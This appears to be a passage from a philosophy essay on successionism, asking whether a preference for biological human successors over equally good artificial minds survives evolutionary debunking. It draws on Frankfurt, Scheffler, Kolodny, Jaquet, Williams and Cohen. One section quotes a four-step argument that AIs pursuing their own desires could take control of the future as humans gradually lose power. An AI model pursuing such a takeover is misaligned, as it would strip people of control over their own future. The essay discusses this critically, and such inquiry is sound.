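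He also distinguishes love from charity. Someone who simply wants to help the poor can accept one poor person in place of another, but a parent won't accept another child in place of their own, however similar the two are. This would explain how Anna can agree that both populations in the matched-successors case are equally happy and wise and still prefer one.

It is less clear that Anna can love people who will live in 2500. She could hardly love them as individuals, but Frankfurt allows that people can love a country or a tradition. Perhaps she loves humanity as a patriot loves a country, as one particular thing with a history. She would then want humanity to continue and would not accept a different population as a substitute. If she would be equally content with any population of humans, including people with no ancestors, her concern is closer to what Frankfurt calls charity.

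Frankfurt's account does not settle whether Anna should be glad of her love. He says that we can love something that we recognize is bad, and that we can't stop just by deciding to. If his own children turned out to be ferociously wicked, he might regret loving them but would probably go on doing so. He and Street could therefore disagree about an attachment that Anna has but would reject on reflection. Frankfurt would say that her love still gives her reasons, while Street would say that it does so only if her judgment that she has those reasons would survive scrutiny.

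### Panickssery's preference for her own kind

In May 2025 Nina Panickssery, a frequent critic of successionism, applied this kind of reply to humanity's successors. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says biology hardwired into her. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and wouldn't want her relatives killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

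She complains that successionists ignore this preference. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worthwhile to try to leave a worthy AI successor, but she rejects choosing extinction because the successor would be better. She would rather have human descendants spread through space more slowly, even if the future contained less total well-being.

When a reader suggested that she was assuming moral realism, Panickssery answered that she had used moral language loosely. She said she values her own family more than other people's, but would find it strange to tell them to value her family more than their own.

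Killing or sterilizing relatives is obviously wrong in itself, so her example doesn't isolate a preference for descent. A better test would be to ask how she would feel if her relatives freely decided to raise artificial children.

Panickssery accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. She compares this to humans evolving from apes, and contrasts it with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a future in which her family became uploads and evolved rapidly inside a computer, provided every generation lived a full life. She values her children for themselves and not as a means to grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she had become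 her own remote descendant, but leans toward yes if she could think about and endorse each step.

Panickssery seems to care about continuity. She isn't attached to *Homo sapiens* as it is now, or even to flesh. One reader asked whether by her "kind" she meant DNA, shared culture or an unbroken chain, and argued that anybody who is content for their grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist of a sort. That goes too far, since a concept can have unclear boundaries and still exclude some things. But the answer matters in the matched-successors case, whose artificial history has each generation freely choosing to raise the next and passing on its culture. Panickssery has an objection to that history if continuity means a chain of births, or something like uploading that preserves the people themselves, but not if it means endorsement.

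### A test for endorsement

Another reader replied to Panickssery that they too had a hardwired preference, for defeating and hurting people who vigorously opposed them, and that they worked hard to restrain it. The fact that an impulse evolved doesn't show that we should act on it. Street's list of judgments that selection encouraged illustrates the same problem, since it includes both that we have reason to help our families and that we have reason to shun or punish people who harm us.

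A third reader defended Panickssery by distinguishing the two impulses. Revenge may have helped our ancestors, but today it often interferes with the other things we want, whereas we can prefer our own kind without giving up other goals. The reader who had raised the objection disagreed, because they wanted happiness for every kind of being and a great variety of minds, and a world with room only for humans would sacrifice both. They hoped for a future with many humans and many sentient AIs. In their view, having an innate drive is different from consciously endorsing it.

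We can make that second step more precise. Anna endorses an evolved preference if it meets three conditions:

1. **Full information.** She would keep the preference if she knew where it came from and what acting on it would do.
2. **Consistency.** It fits with her other aims, or she cares about it enough to accept what it costs them.
3. **Stability.** It would last if she thought about it for longer and heard the best case against it.

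Learning where a desire came from can weaken it, even if the desire can't be true or false. Someone who discovers that an advertisement made them want an expensive watch may stop wanting it, because they don't want advertisers to control them. Few parents react this way when they learn about Hamilton's rule. The table shows how the test might turn out for a person with fairly ordinary values.

| Attitude | Full information | Consistency | Stability |
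|---|---|---|---|
| Love for one's own children | Survives | Mostly fits, though it can conflict with fairness to other people's children | Usually lasts |
| Desire for revenge | May weaken once we see that it evolved to deter enemies | Often conflicts with safety, peace and friendship | Often fades as anger passes |
| Hostility to foreigners | Often depends on false beliefs about them | Conflicts with fairness and with the benefits of cooperation | Often fades with acquaintance |
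| Preference for human successors | Uncertain, because we don't know its origin | Fits easily when all else is equal, but less well when artificial lives would be better | Unknown |

A person can also endorse only part of an evolved preference. Most people reject blood feuds but still want courts to punish murderers. A father can endorse his love for his daughter while disapproving of his urge to get her a job that another applicant deserves.

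The first condition is difficult for Anna because her preference for the species might come from kin feeling, group loyalty, a response to resemblance or her culture, and she would have to ask whether she would keep it in each case. If she had spent her life resisting the loyalty that makes people despise foreigners, she might disown the preference on learning that it came from that loyalty. But she might reply that wanting humans to continue doesn't require her to despise anyone. In the matched-successors case, she can prefer the human future while wishing the artificial population well. Her preference would be harder to endorse if acting on it meant mistreating artificial minds that already existed.

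The test also can't rule out every ugly preference. A man could hate foreigners simply for being foreign, understand exactly how he came to hate them, and have no other value that conflicts with his hatred. He would pass the test. On Street's theory he is like the creature that values death, and we can oppose him but can't show that he has made a mistake. Many people would count this result against constructivism, but Anna has to accept it if she wants the theory to protect her own preference.

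### Whether reflection has an end

Another reader of Panickssery's essay said their values had changed so much between 2010 and 2025 that their younger self would have been horrified. They had resisted some of the changes for months but fully endorsed the result. They expected to change again, in ways that would horrify them now.

Suppose Anna would stop caring about descent if she lived among artificial minds for thirty years. Her preference plausibly fails the third condition if she would stop because she learned what those minds are like, and plausibly doesn't if she would stop because they manipulated her. She might also just get used to them, and it is hard to say whether that counts as reflection. Constructivism does little to settle the question, because present and future Anna would each be right by her own values. Greif objects that constructivism doesn't let us evaluate our distant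 past and future selves.

Panickssery's condition that each generation must endorse the change has a similar problem. A long series of small changes, each welcome at the time, could produce a world that the first generation would have hated. She could also require the first generation to approve of the final result, but we can't consult people about a future that nobody can yet describe.

### What the reply gives up

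If Anna defends her preference in this way, she can no longer claim that everyone has reason to share it. The seminar handout points out that even if Anna's values imply that Boris should favor humans, it doesn't follow that Boris has any reason to. On Street's theory, whether he does depends on his own values, which is why Greif considers the theory a form of relativism about individuals. Anna must therefore give up the belief that a Martian who doesn't care about human descendants has reason to favor them.

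The people building AI can use the same defense. Anna could not call it a mistake if a developer felt toward an artificial mind roughly what parents feel toward a child, knew that this feeling evolved to protect human babies, and endorsed it after long reflection.

People differ about this. One opponent of the preference for descendants reports feeling no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to an AI civilization of that time, because neither is likely to share many of the opponent's present values. Asked whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, the opponent said they didn't plan to have children and would rather spend their time on other work, including robots. They added that existing robots were not generally superior to babies.

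Some critics of successionism nevertheless recommend that people defend their own goals and their own lineage without justifying them in objective terms. Another writer argues that this advice would lead to succession anyway:

1. If everyone may pursue their own desires without justifying them, the founders and employees of AI companies may go on building more powerful AI.
2. The AIs may then pursue their own desires too, which could include taking control of the future.
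3. A rule against aggression would not be enough to prevent this, because humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights.
4. The future would therefore go to whoever has the most power, and that may not be humans for long.

The writer says that if Anna tries to avoid this conclusion by proposing a standard of value that everyone should follow, she has to accept that replacing humanity might be best by that standard.

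The four steps are a serious problem for anyone who holds only that people should do what they want. The last point is less convincing, because Anna could propose a standard for settling disagreements without ranking the possible successors. She could say, for instance, that no small group may impose an irreversible change on everyone else. That principle would forbid AI companies from replacing humanity against people's wishes, even if the replacements would be happier. But it is a moral principle, and she would have to defend it to people who reject it.

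### What most people want

A preference can matter politically without being true. If most people in a town want to keep an old wood, the council has a reason to keep it, without anyone having to prove that the wood is objectively valuable. Panickssery thinks that most people share her wish for humanity to continue, and she hopes to work with them to prevent its end.

The wish for humanity to survive is easier to share than a preference for one's own family. If Anna and Boris each put their own children first, they may compete for the same school place or medicine. But if they both want humanity to survive, they can vote for the same laws even if their reasons differ.

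It is less certain how many people want biological successors in particular. One of Panickssery's readers thought that preferences about what should come after us vary so much that no outcome would please more than half the population. Another replied that most people surely don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Both could be right, since people can reject replacement now and still disagree about what they want for the year 3000.

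Majorities can also change their minds. One reader suggested that most people might decide on reflection that having a child without genetic or other enhancements is a form of child abuse, for instance because the child would be more likely to suffer. Panickssery agreed that outcomes many people regard as good might go against her interests. If a preference has weight only because many people share it, hers would lose that weight once most people disagreed with her.

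Majority support alone doesn't justify a preference, since majorities have often wanted to drive out minorities. Anna can reply that expelling a minority frustrates the wishes of people who already exist, whereas an AI that nobody has built has no wish to exist. One reader used this argument to deny that preferring human successors is an immoral kind of speciesism. Another was unconvinced, because beings like us would be glad to exist if we created them. Even if the argument works, it applies only until someone builds the AIs. If they are conscious, their wishes will count too, and they may come to outnumber us.

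The majority's wishes would also do little to prevent the artificial history in the matched-successors case, where humanity ends because people freely choose to raise artificial children. A government could make it easier to raise human children, but few people would think it could rightly force anyone to have them.

If Anna mainly wants the human line to continue, she may not need everyone to share her preference. One proposal would give everything within a billion light-years to people with ordinary human attachments and the rest of the reachable universe to impartial utilitarians. This division won't satisfy people who care about what happens in the other group's share. Someone who can't bear the thought of animals suffering in the wild, for example, won't accept more territory as compensation. But Anna could accept the division if she wants humanity to have descendants and doesn't mind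 if others have successors of a different kind.

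## Reasons for partiality that do not rest on the intuition

Endorsing a preference gives Anna no reason to think it correct. If she still believes that descent matters after learning that her intuition is off track, she needs other support for the belief, but according to the third premise of the debunking argument, she has none.

In the matched-successors case, a reason can support her belief only if it applies to people born five hundred years from now and does not apply just as well to the artificial population. Philosophers who defend partiality have mostly been thinking about friends and children, so many of their reasons don't meet both conditions.

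### Relationships

On Samuel Scheffler's account, part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is treating the other person's needs as special reasons to act. Suppose Maria says she values her friendship with Tom in this way, but never gives his troubles more weight than a stranger's. On this view, she doesn't really value the friendship. If she has good reason to value it, she therefore has good reason to be partial to Tom. *Parental Partiality and Future Children* (Douglas 2019) describes this as a view on which partiality is part of what makes up the relationship.

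Scheffler does not mention genes in his account, which covers friends and spouses as well as children. But we still need to know which relationships we have good reason to value, since white separatists may value their tie to one another too.

Niko Kolodny proposed in 2010 that a shared history can give people reason to be partial to each other, as Brewer-Davis explains in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*. If a traveler gets help from many people along the road, he owes each of them thanks, but he can move on once he has repaid them. If he gets the same help from a single companion, he has reason to go on caring about that companion indefinitely. Kolodny thinks that friendships and many family ties are long histories of such encounters, and that they call for a response that resembles gratitude for a single favor but goes beyond it.

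Nobody alive today will share a history of this kind with anyone born in 2500. Kolodny also allows for a looser tie between people with similar personal histories, such as having attended the same school or worked on a cure for cancer. They have reason for solidarity, perhaps even if they never meet. That could connect Anna to a cancer researcher in 2500. But both populations in the matched-successors case are still working on our unsolved problems, so she would have the same reason for solidarity with artificial researchers.

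Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why shared encounters matter. Kolodny denies that relationships among pirates justify partiality, because pirates come together to harm others. Yet one pirate may have nursed another through scurvy and received a hand-carved peg leg in return. Brewer-Davis suggests that encounters matter because people influence each other during them. This account doesn't give Anna a reason for partiality toward people in 2500 either, because she can influence them but they can't influence her.

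If a biological tie could justify partiality by itself, Anna would not need any shared history. Beverley and Beebe, in *Blood is Thick but Unique Ability is Thicker*, list Kolodny among the philosophers who think such ties are part of what makes us responsible for our relatives. They discuss Jeff McMahan's example of a sperm donor who learns that a child conceived with his sperm needs a bone marrow transplant. It may seem that he ought to donate marrow, although he has never met the child and gave up all legal responsibility. Beverley and Beebe suspect that people react this way because they assume few others could provide suitable marrow.

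Researchers gave each of 240 people one of eight stories about a four-year-old with leukemia and asked whether a suitable donor had a responsibility to donate, scoring the answers from 2 to 14. Participants thought that people raising the child had this responsibility, whether or not they were the biological parents. They judged sperm and egg donors no more responsible than a suitable stranger on the other side of the country. Across all eight stories, raising the child added about 3.1 points to the score, and being biologically related added about 1.5. In a second study, participants held sperm donors responsible only if few other people could help.

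The comparison between donors and strangers involved only about 60 people on each side, too few to rule out a modest difference. The egg-donor story also contains an error, at least as printed in the draft, because the husband's sperm fertilizes one of the mother's own eggs, which leaves the "donor" unrelated to the child. Still, the study casts some doubt on whether McMahan's example is about ancestry. Even if a donor has special reasons regarding his own child, it doesn't follow that Anna has any regarding a descendant twenty generations away.

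Simon Keller thinks that our reasons for partiality come from the individuals we love, not from our relationships with them. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates this with two burning houses, one with your parents inside and the other with two strangers. If someone asks why you saved your parents, you would answer on the relationship view that they are your parents, and on Keller's view that they are Mike and Jean. The strangers may be just as valuable, but Douglas explains that Keller thinks your relationship with your parents allows their value to give you reasons that not everyone has.

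Keller's theory fits how love feels, since a good father thinks about his daughter and not about fatherhood. But Anna can't name anybody who will live in 2500, and the individuals in the two populations are equally valuable. Only some relationship could make one group's value count for more with her, and the theory leaves open whether ancestry is enough.

Partiality is hard to justify even toward children who will be born soon. Douglas imagines a couple who win £10,000 before conceiving a child and save it for the child's education instead of giving it to a charity for schools in Africa. They cannot yet be attached to a particular child. If a phone call made the father fifteen minutes late to a fertility clinic, a different sperm would fertilize the egg, and the couple would not feel that they had lost anyone. Douglas allows that their future obligations may give them reasons for partiality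 now, since they will soon owe support to a child and shouldn't make themselves unable to give it. Anna will never owe such support to someone in 2500. Douglas thinks a genetic tie might provide some reason for partiality, but only a weak one.

Perhaps Anna's concern could reach the far future one generation at a time. The philosopher John Passmore wrote of a chain of love, in which we care about our children, who will care about theirs, and so on. If Anna wants her children to be happy, she has reason to want things to go well for whomever they love. This argument extends to 2500, but the chain can continue without biological descent. In the artificial history, people love their artificial children, who love the next generation.

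Another possible reason for partiality is responsibility for having brought someone into existence. Anna, along with thousands of other people, will help cause all her descendants to exist. But the people who build artificial minds cause them to exist much more deliberately. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that, for this reason, we might owe more to conscious AIs we create than to human strangers.

In *Family History*, David Velleman argues that it is valuable to have relationships with one's biological relatives, and points out that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child recognizes something like this value. If he is right, people grown from synthesized DNA would miss something important, because they would have no biological relatives to know. But they could have children in the ordinary way, and those children would know their biological parents and lack only a connection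 to us. Velleman's argument therefore supports a world with biological families, whether or not those families descend from anyone alive today.

### Humanity as an extended family

Anna might say that all humans are her relatives, only more distant ones. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* sets out this argument as a defense of favoring humans over animals, and then rejects it:

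1. Family members have stronger moral reasons to help one another than strangers do.
2. Part of the explanation is that they are related by ancestry.
3. All living humans are more closely related to one another than to any animal.
4. Even the most distantly related humans, who by one estimate are fiftieth cousins, are related closely enough to have a substantial reason to help one another. Our relatedness to animals gives us a much weaker reason, or none.
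5. Every human therefore has a substantial reason regarding other humans that they don't have regarding animals.

The argument has an advantage over the claim that humans matter more because they are intelligent, since it also covers people with severe cognitive disabilities. It would also suit Anna well, because our descendants in 2500 will be related to us, while artificial minds share no ancestors with us.

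The paper challenges the fourth step with two cases. In one, a seventh cousin you have never met comes to your door. He is in financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a sizable loan from you would probably rescue him. In the other, the visitor is in the same trouble, but scientists made him from nonliving material, and he ended up with adoptive parents by mistake. Neither he nor anyone else knows where he came from. He is physically and psychologically just like other people, but he is less closely related to you than an oak tree is.

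According to the paper, you have equally strong reasons to help both men. If so, being someone's seventh cousin counts for little or nothing. A more distant relation surely can't count for more, so being fiftieth cousins can't give people a substantial reason to favor each other.

We can extend this argument to descendants. The paper measures distance by counting generations through the most recent common ancestor, which gives 2 for siblings, 4 for first cousins and 16 for seventh cousins. A descendant twenty generations after Anna is at a distance of 20, further from her than a seventh cousin. If relatedness gives her no reason to prefer her seventh cousin to the man without ancestors, it gives her no reason to prefer that descendant either. She could reply that direct descent is a different kind of relation from being a cousin, but then she would no longer be arguing that humanity is an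 extended family.

The paper grants that you probably have a much stronger reason to help the man at the door if he is your long-lost brother, even though you share no history. It explains this by the benefits of a social norm. People do much better if a few others care about them a great deal, and the norm of putting close relatives first provides this for most of us. Helping your brother supports that norm. A norm of slightly favoring seventh cousins would do people little good and would sometimes divert help from those who need it more.

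One could argue that the paper's verdict doesn't apply to successors, because the two men already exist and need help, while the matched-successors case is about who will exist. A couple might treat an adopted child and a biological child alike and still have hoped for a biological one. Likewise, Anna can agree that both visitors have an equal claim on her and still prefer that humanity have biological descendants. But she can't defend that preference by appealing to what relatives owe each other, because the verdict is that distant relatives owe each other nothing extra.

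### Justifying a preference by something else

Anna could try to justify her preference by another feature that usually goes with descent, such as continuing our culture. François Jaquet, who traces belief in human superiority largely to tribalism, objects to arguments of this form in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (2024). He argues that a feature can justify discrimination only if the discrimination is based on that feature, meaning that the feature causes it.

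He imagines a planet where all bald aliens are sad and all hairy aliens are happy. Rick, who is bald, believes that sad people's interests count for more, so he favors bald aliens. Rick isn't a racist, because he is responding to sadness. Another bald alien favors his own race simply because it is his own. He helps the same people as Rick, but their sadness can't justify what he does, even if sad people's interests really do count for more.

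Jaquet retells Rick's story with a looser connection between race and mood. Most bald aliens are sad, and Rick uses baldness as a quick way to identify sad people. Then a parasite makes the hairy aliens just as miserable, and Rick immediately stops favoring the bald, which shows that he never cared about race itself.

The matched-successors case tests Anna's preference in the same way. If she prefers human successors because they will keep our culture alive, she should become indifferent when she learns that the artificial population will too. If she doesn't, culture was not her reason, and by Jaquet's principle it can't justify her preference. When she thinks about real AI systems, she could reasonably use descent as Rick uses baldness, because we have good evidence that our descendants will be conscious and much less evidence about machines. But her preference would then be for conscious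 successors, and it should change with the evidence.

Jaquet admits that his argument doesn't rule out starting to discriminate on a better basis, so Anna could still come to favor human successors for a good reason. But Jaquet replies that people find such replacement reasons plausible mainly because they fit the feeling that humans matter more, and if that feeling is a response to something irrelevant, fitting it doesn't count in their favor. This reply seems right when a principle has no other appeal, but it is less convincing for the principle that consciousness matters, which people have many other grounds to accept.

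He also considers being born of human parents. He agrees that this picks out exactly the members of our species (which would no longer be true if we grew people from synthesized DNA), but he calls it morally irrelevant. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet supports this kind of claim with the principle that we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings who differ only in biological properties, such as skin color or sex. This principle explains why many kinds of discrimination are wrong. Anna could object that ancestry is a relation between people, not a property of their bodies, and Jaquet notes that most people think special relationships create special duties. But so far neither relationships nor relatedness has given her a special reason to favor distant descendants.

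### Shared humanity

We often act for the reason that someone is a human being, and Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to demand a further reason. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he denied that there is any point of view of the universe from which human beings could be more or less important than other creatures. He held that things matter to somebody, and that when we ask what matters, we are the ones asking. He contrasted acting for the reason that someone is human with racism, because racists usually feel they must claim something more about their victims, for instance that they are stupid or dishonest, as though race alone were not enough.

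Williams also imagined aliens coming to Earth. He thought films like *Independence Day*, in which the aliens want to destroy us, make the question too easy, so his aliens are benevolent, reasonable, and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, and they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the aliens on principle, and he thought the only question left was which side we were on.

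Singer replied in 2009 that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make doubts about their cause look like treason. He said the question divides the world into "us" and "them" and ignores whether our side is right. His reply is strong against anyone who thinks loyalty settles a moral question. Williams would have answered that Singer is still looking for a neutral judge where there isn't one. But calling our values human values means only that humans hold them. They don't have to favor humans, and Singer's own values don't.

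If Williams is right, there is no moral truth for the intuition to have missed, so Anna's preference is safe from debunking. This defense is much like endorsing the preference without further grounds, and it gives the Martian no reason to share it.

Williams's example also doesn't test whether biological descent matters. People under alien rule would lose their independence and part of their culture, but their children would still be our biological descendants. In the artificial history, our culture survives and nobody rules over anyone, but biological descent ends. Someone who would resist the aliens might therefore not object to the artificial history.

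The alien fleet in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post more closely resembles the one in *Independence Day*, which he mentions as a source of ideas for fighting back. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. We can test whether descent plays any part in our reaction by changing who is on each side. We would fight just as hard if the fleet carried human descendants of a lost expedition who planned to kill us. Many people would also want to stop aliens from destroying a peaceful community of artificial minds, even if the aliens would leave humans alone. If so, people mainly object to killing.

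Qi (2016), in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, defends a milder kind of loyalty to humanity. Qi agrees that a bare biological classification would create no obligations. But he thinks that belonging to the same species usually involves much more, including rational autonomy, common values and social bonds, and that these together give us special obligations to our fellow humans. He limits those obligations in three ways:

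- **Comparable interests.** I may give the last piece of chocolate cake to my own child if another child wants it equally, but not if the other child is starving.
- **Private resources.** I may spend my own money on my child, but an official may not give her child a public job that another applicant deserves.
- **Help, not harm.** A father may save his own child from drowning before a stranger's child, but he may not take food from a starving child to feed his own.

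The artificial population shares nearly everything on Qi's list, so his argument would support obligations to it as well. His restriction on public resources is also a problem for Anna, because who inherits the future is a public question. Even if she has special obligations to humans, a government could not use those obligations to justify favoring human successors, though she could still leave her own money to a human cause.

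### Carrying on what we value

Scheffler has also written about the future of humanity as a whole. Besides the catastrophe thirty days after your death, he considers a world in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one will come after the people now alive. He thinks that many of them would lose interest in much of what they do. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he uses reactions like these to argue that we already have strong reasons to want humanity to survive, without any principle about maximizing well-being. He describes four:

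| Scheffler's reason | How it works | Does it favor biological descendants in the matched-successors case? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Many of our activities would seem less worthwhile if nobody came after us | No, because artificial minds could use our cures and finish our research |
| Love | Many of us love humanity and want it to survive | Yes, if we love the human species or line |
| Valuation | Valuing science, music or friendship includes wanting it to last | No, because the artificial population keeps all of these going |
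| Reciprocity | Future people depend on us, and our activities depend on them for part of their value | No, because the same holds between us and artificial successors |

Three of Scheffler's reasons don't distinguish between kinds of successor, but he was writing about whether there will be future generations, not about a choice between kinds. Love, another of his reasons, might distinguish between them, since someone who loves humanity as a particular thing, in the way Frankfurt describes, won't accept a substitute merely because it is just as good.

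Scheffler connects this with a kind of conservatism that G. A. Cohen defended. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have reason to keep it rather than replace it, even with something slightly better. One of his examples was All Souls College, Oxford. Most people think it matters whether we preserve a fine old college or exchange it for an equally good new one, though it wouldn't matter if only the amount of value counted. Humanity is valuable and already exists, so Anna could say that we have reason to preserve it rather than replace it with an artificial population that is no better.

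This may be her best argument. It applies to the far future, because humanity can last a very long time. It also doesn't rely on the idea that relatives matter more, since people also want to preserve buildings and languages. And it would explain why she might give up human successors if the artificial lives were far better, since Cohen didn't claim that we should preserve things no matter what we give up by doing so.

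But Cohen's principle doesn't settle whether humanity continues through births or through the continuity of what we value, because we have to know what the valuable thing is before we can say whether it has survived. A college lasts for centuries, although none of its members descend from earlier ones, because its existing members choose new ones, teach them its customs and hand over its work. If humanity is like a college in this respect, the artificial history doesn't replace it. Humans raise artificial children, who join an existing society and eventually make up all of its members. The artificial history does end humanity if humanity is more like a family line or a breed of horse.

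Anna might answer that the human species is valuable in its own right, and that its extinction would be a loss even if human culture survived, just as the extinction of tigers would be a loss even if we had robots that behaved like them. This is reasonable, but it concerns the species rather than descent.

### What independent support would look like

The debunker can ask whether these arguments merely reintroduce the feelings already under suspicion. Kolodny starts from a list of relationships that most people think justify partiality, which includes families but not races. Selection plausibly influenced that list. Brewer-Davis explicitly addresses readers who already accept that reasons of partiality exist, so she doesn't try to answer someone who doubts them all. Scheffler relies on how we would react to the end of humanity, and Cohen on our reluctance to replace what we have, which may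 partly be a general dislike of loss. If all these reactions come from a few evolved attachments, citing them together supports Anna's belief little more than citing one.

The case against her also relies on intuition, since the verdict about the two men at the door is simply how the matter strikes the person who thinks about it. Its one advantage is that kin selection would not have led us to expect it. But kin selection would not have led us to expect much concern for a seventh cousin either, since his relatedness (r) is only about 1/33,000. An intuition that gives him no priority may just show that the evolved feeling does not extend to such distant relatives.

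A better sign of independence is that an argument could convince someone who doesn't have the feeling. An intelligent sea urchin, whose species never meets its young, might see nothing special in being someone's brother, but it could still follow the argument about social norms. That argument rests on a claim about what makes human lives go well, which psychologists could test, and on the assumption that it matters whether they go well. Kahane would say that evolution also explains why we accept the assumption, but Boris already accepts it, so Anna could use it in an argument with him.

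The argument about norms also has consequences that some people won't like. It gives a brother special weight because the custom benefits people, and it would stop doing so if the custom did more harm than good. This makes it look less like a rationalization than an argument that supported only what Anna already felt.

She could make a similar argument about successors if psychologists found that people become depressed and stop planning for the future when they believe that the human line will end. That would be a strong reason not to end it, and the sea urchin could understand it. But the reason would rest on those people's well-being, so it would not apply in the matched-successors case, where people choose to let the line end and die old among friends.
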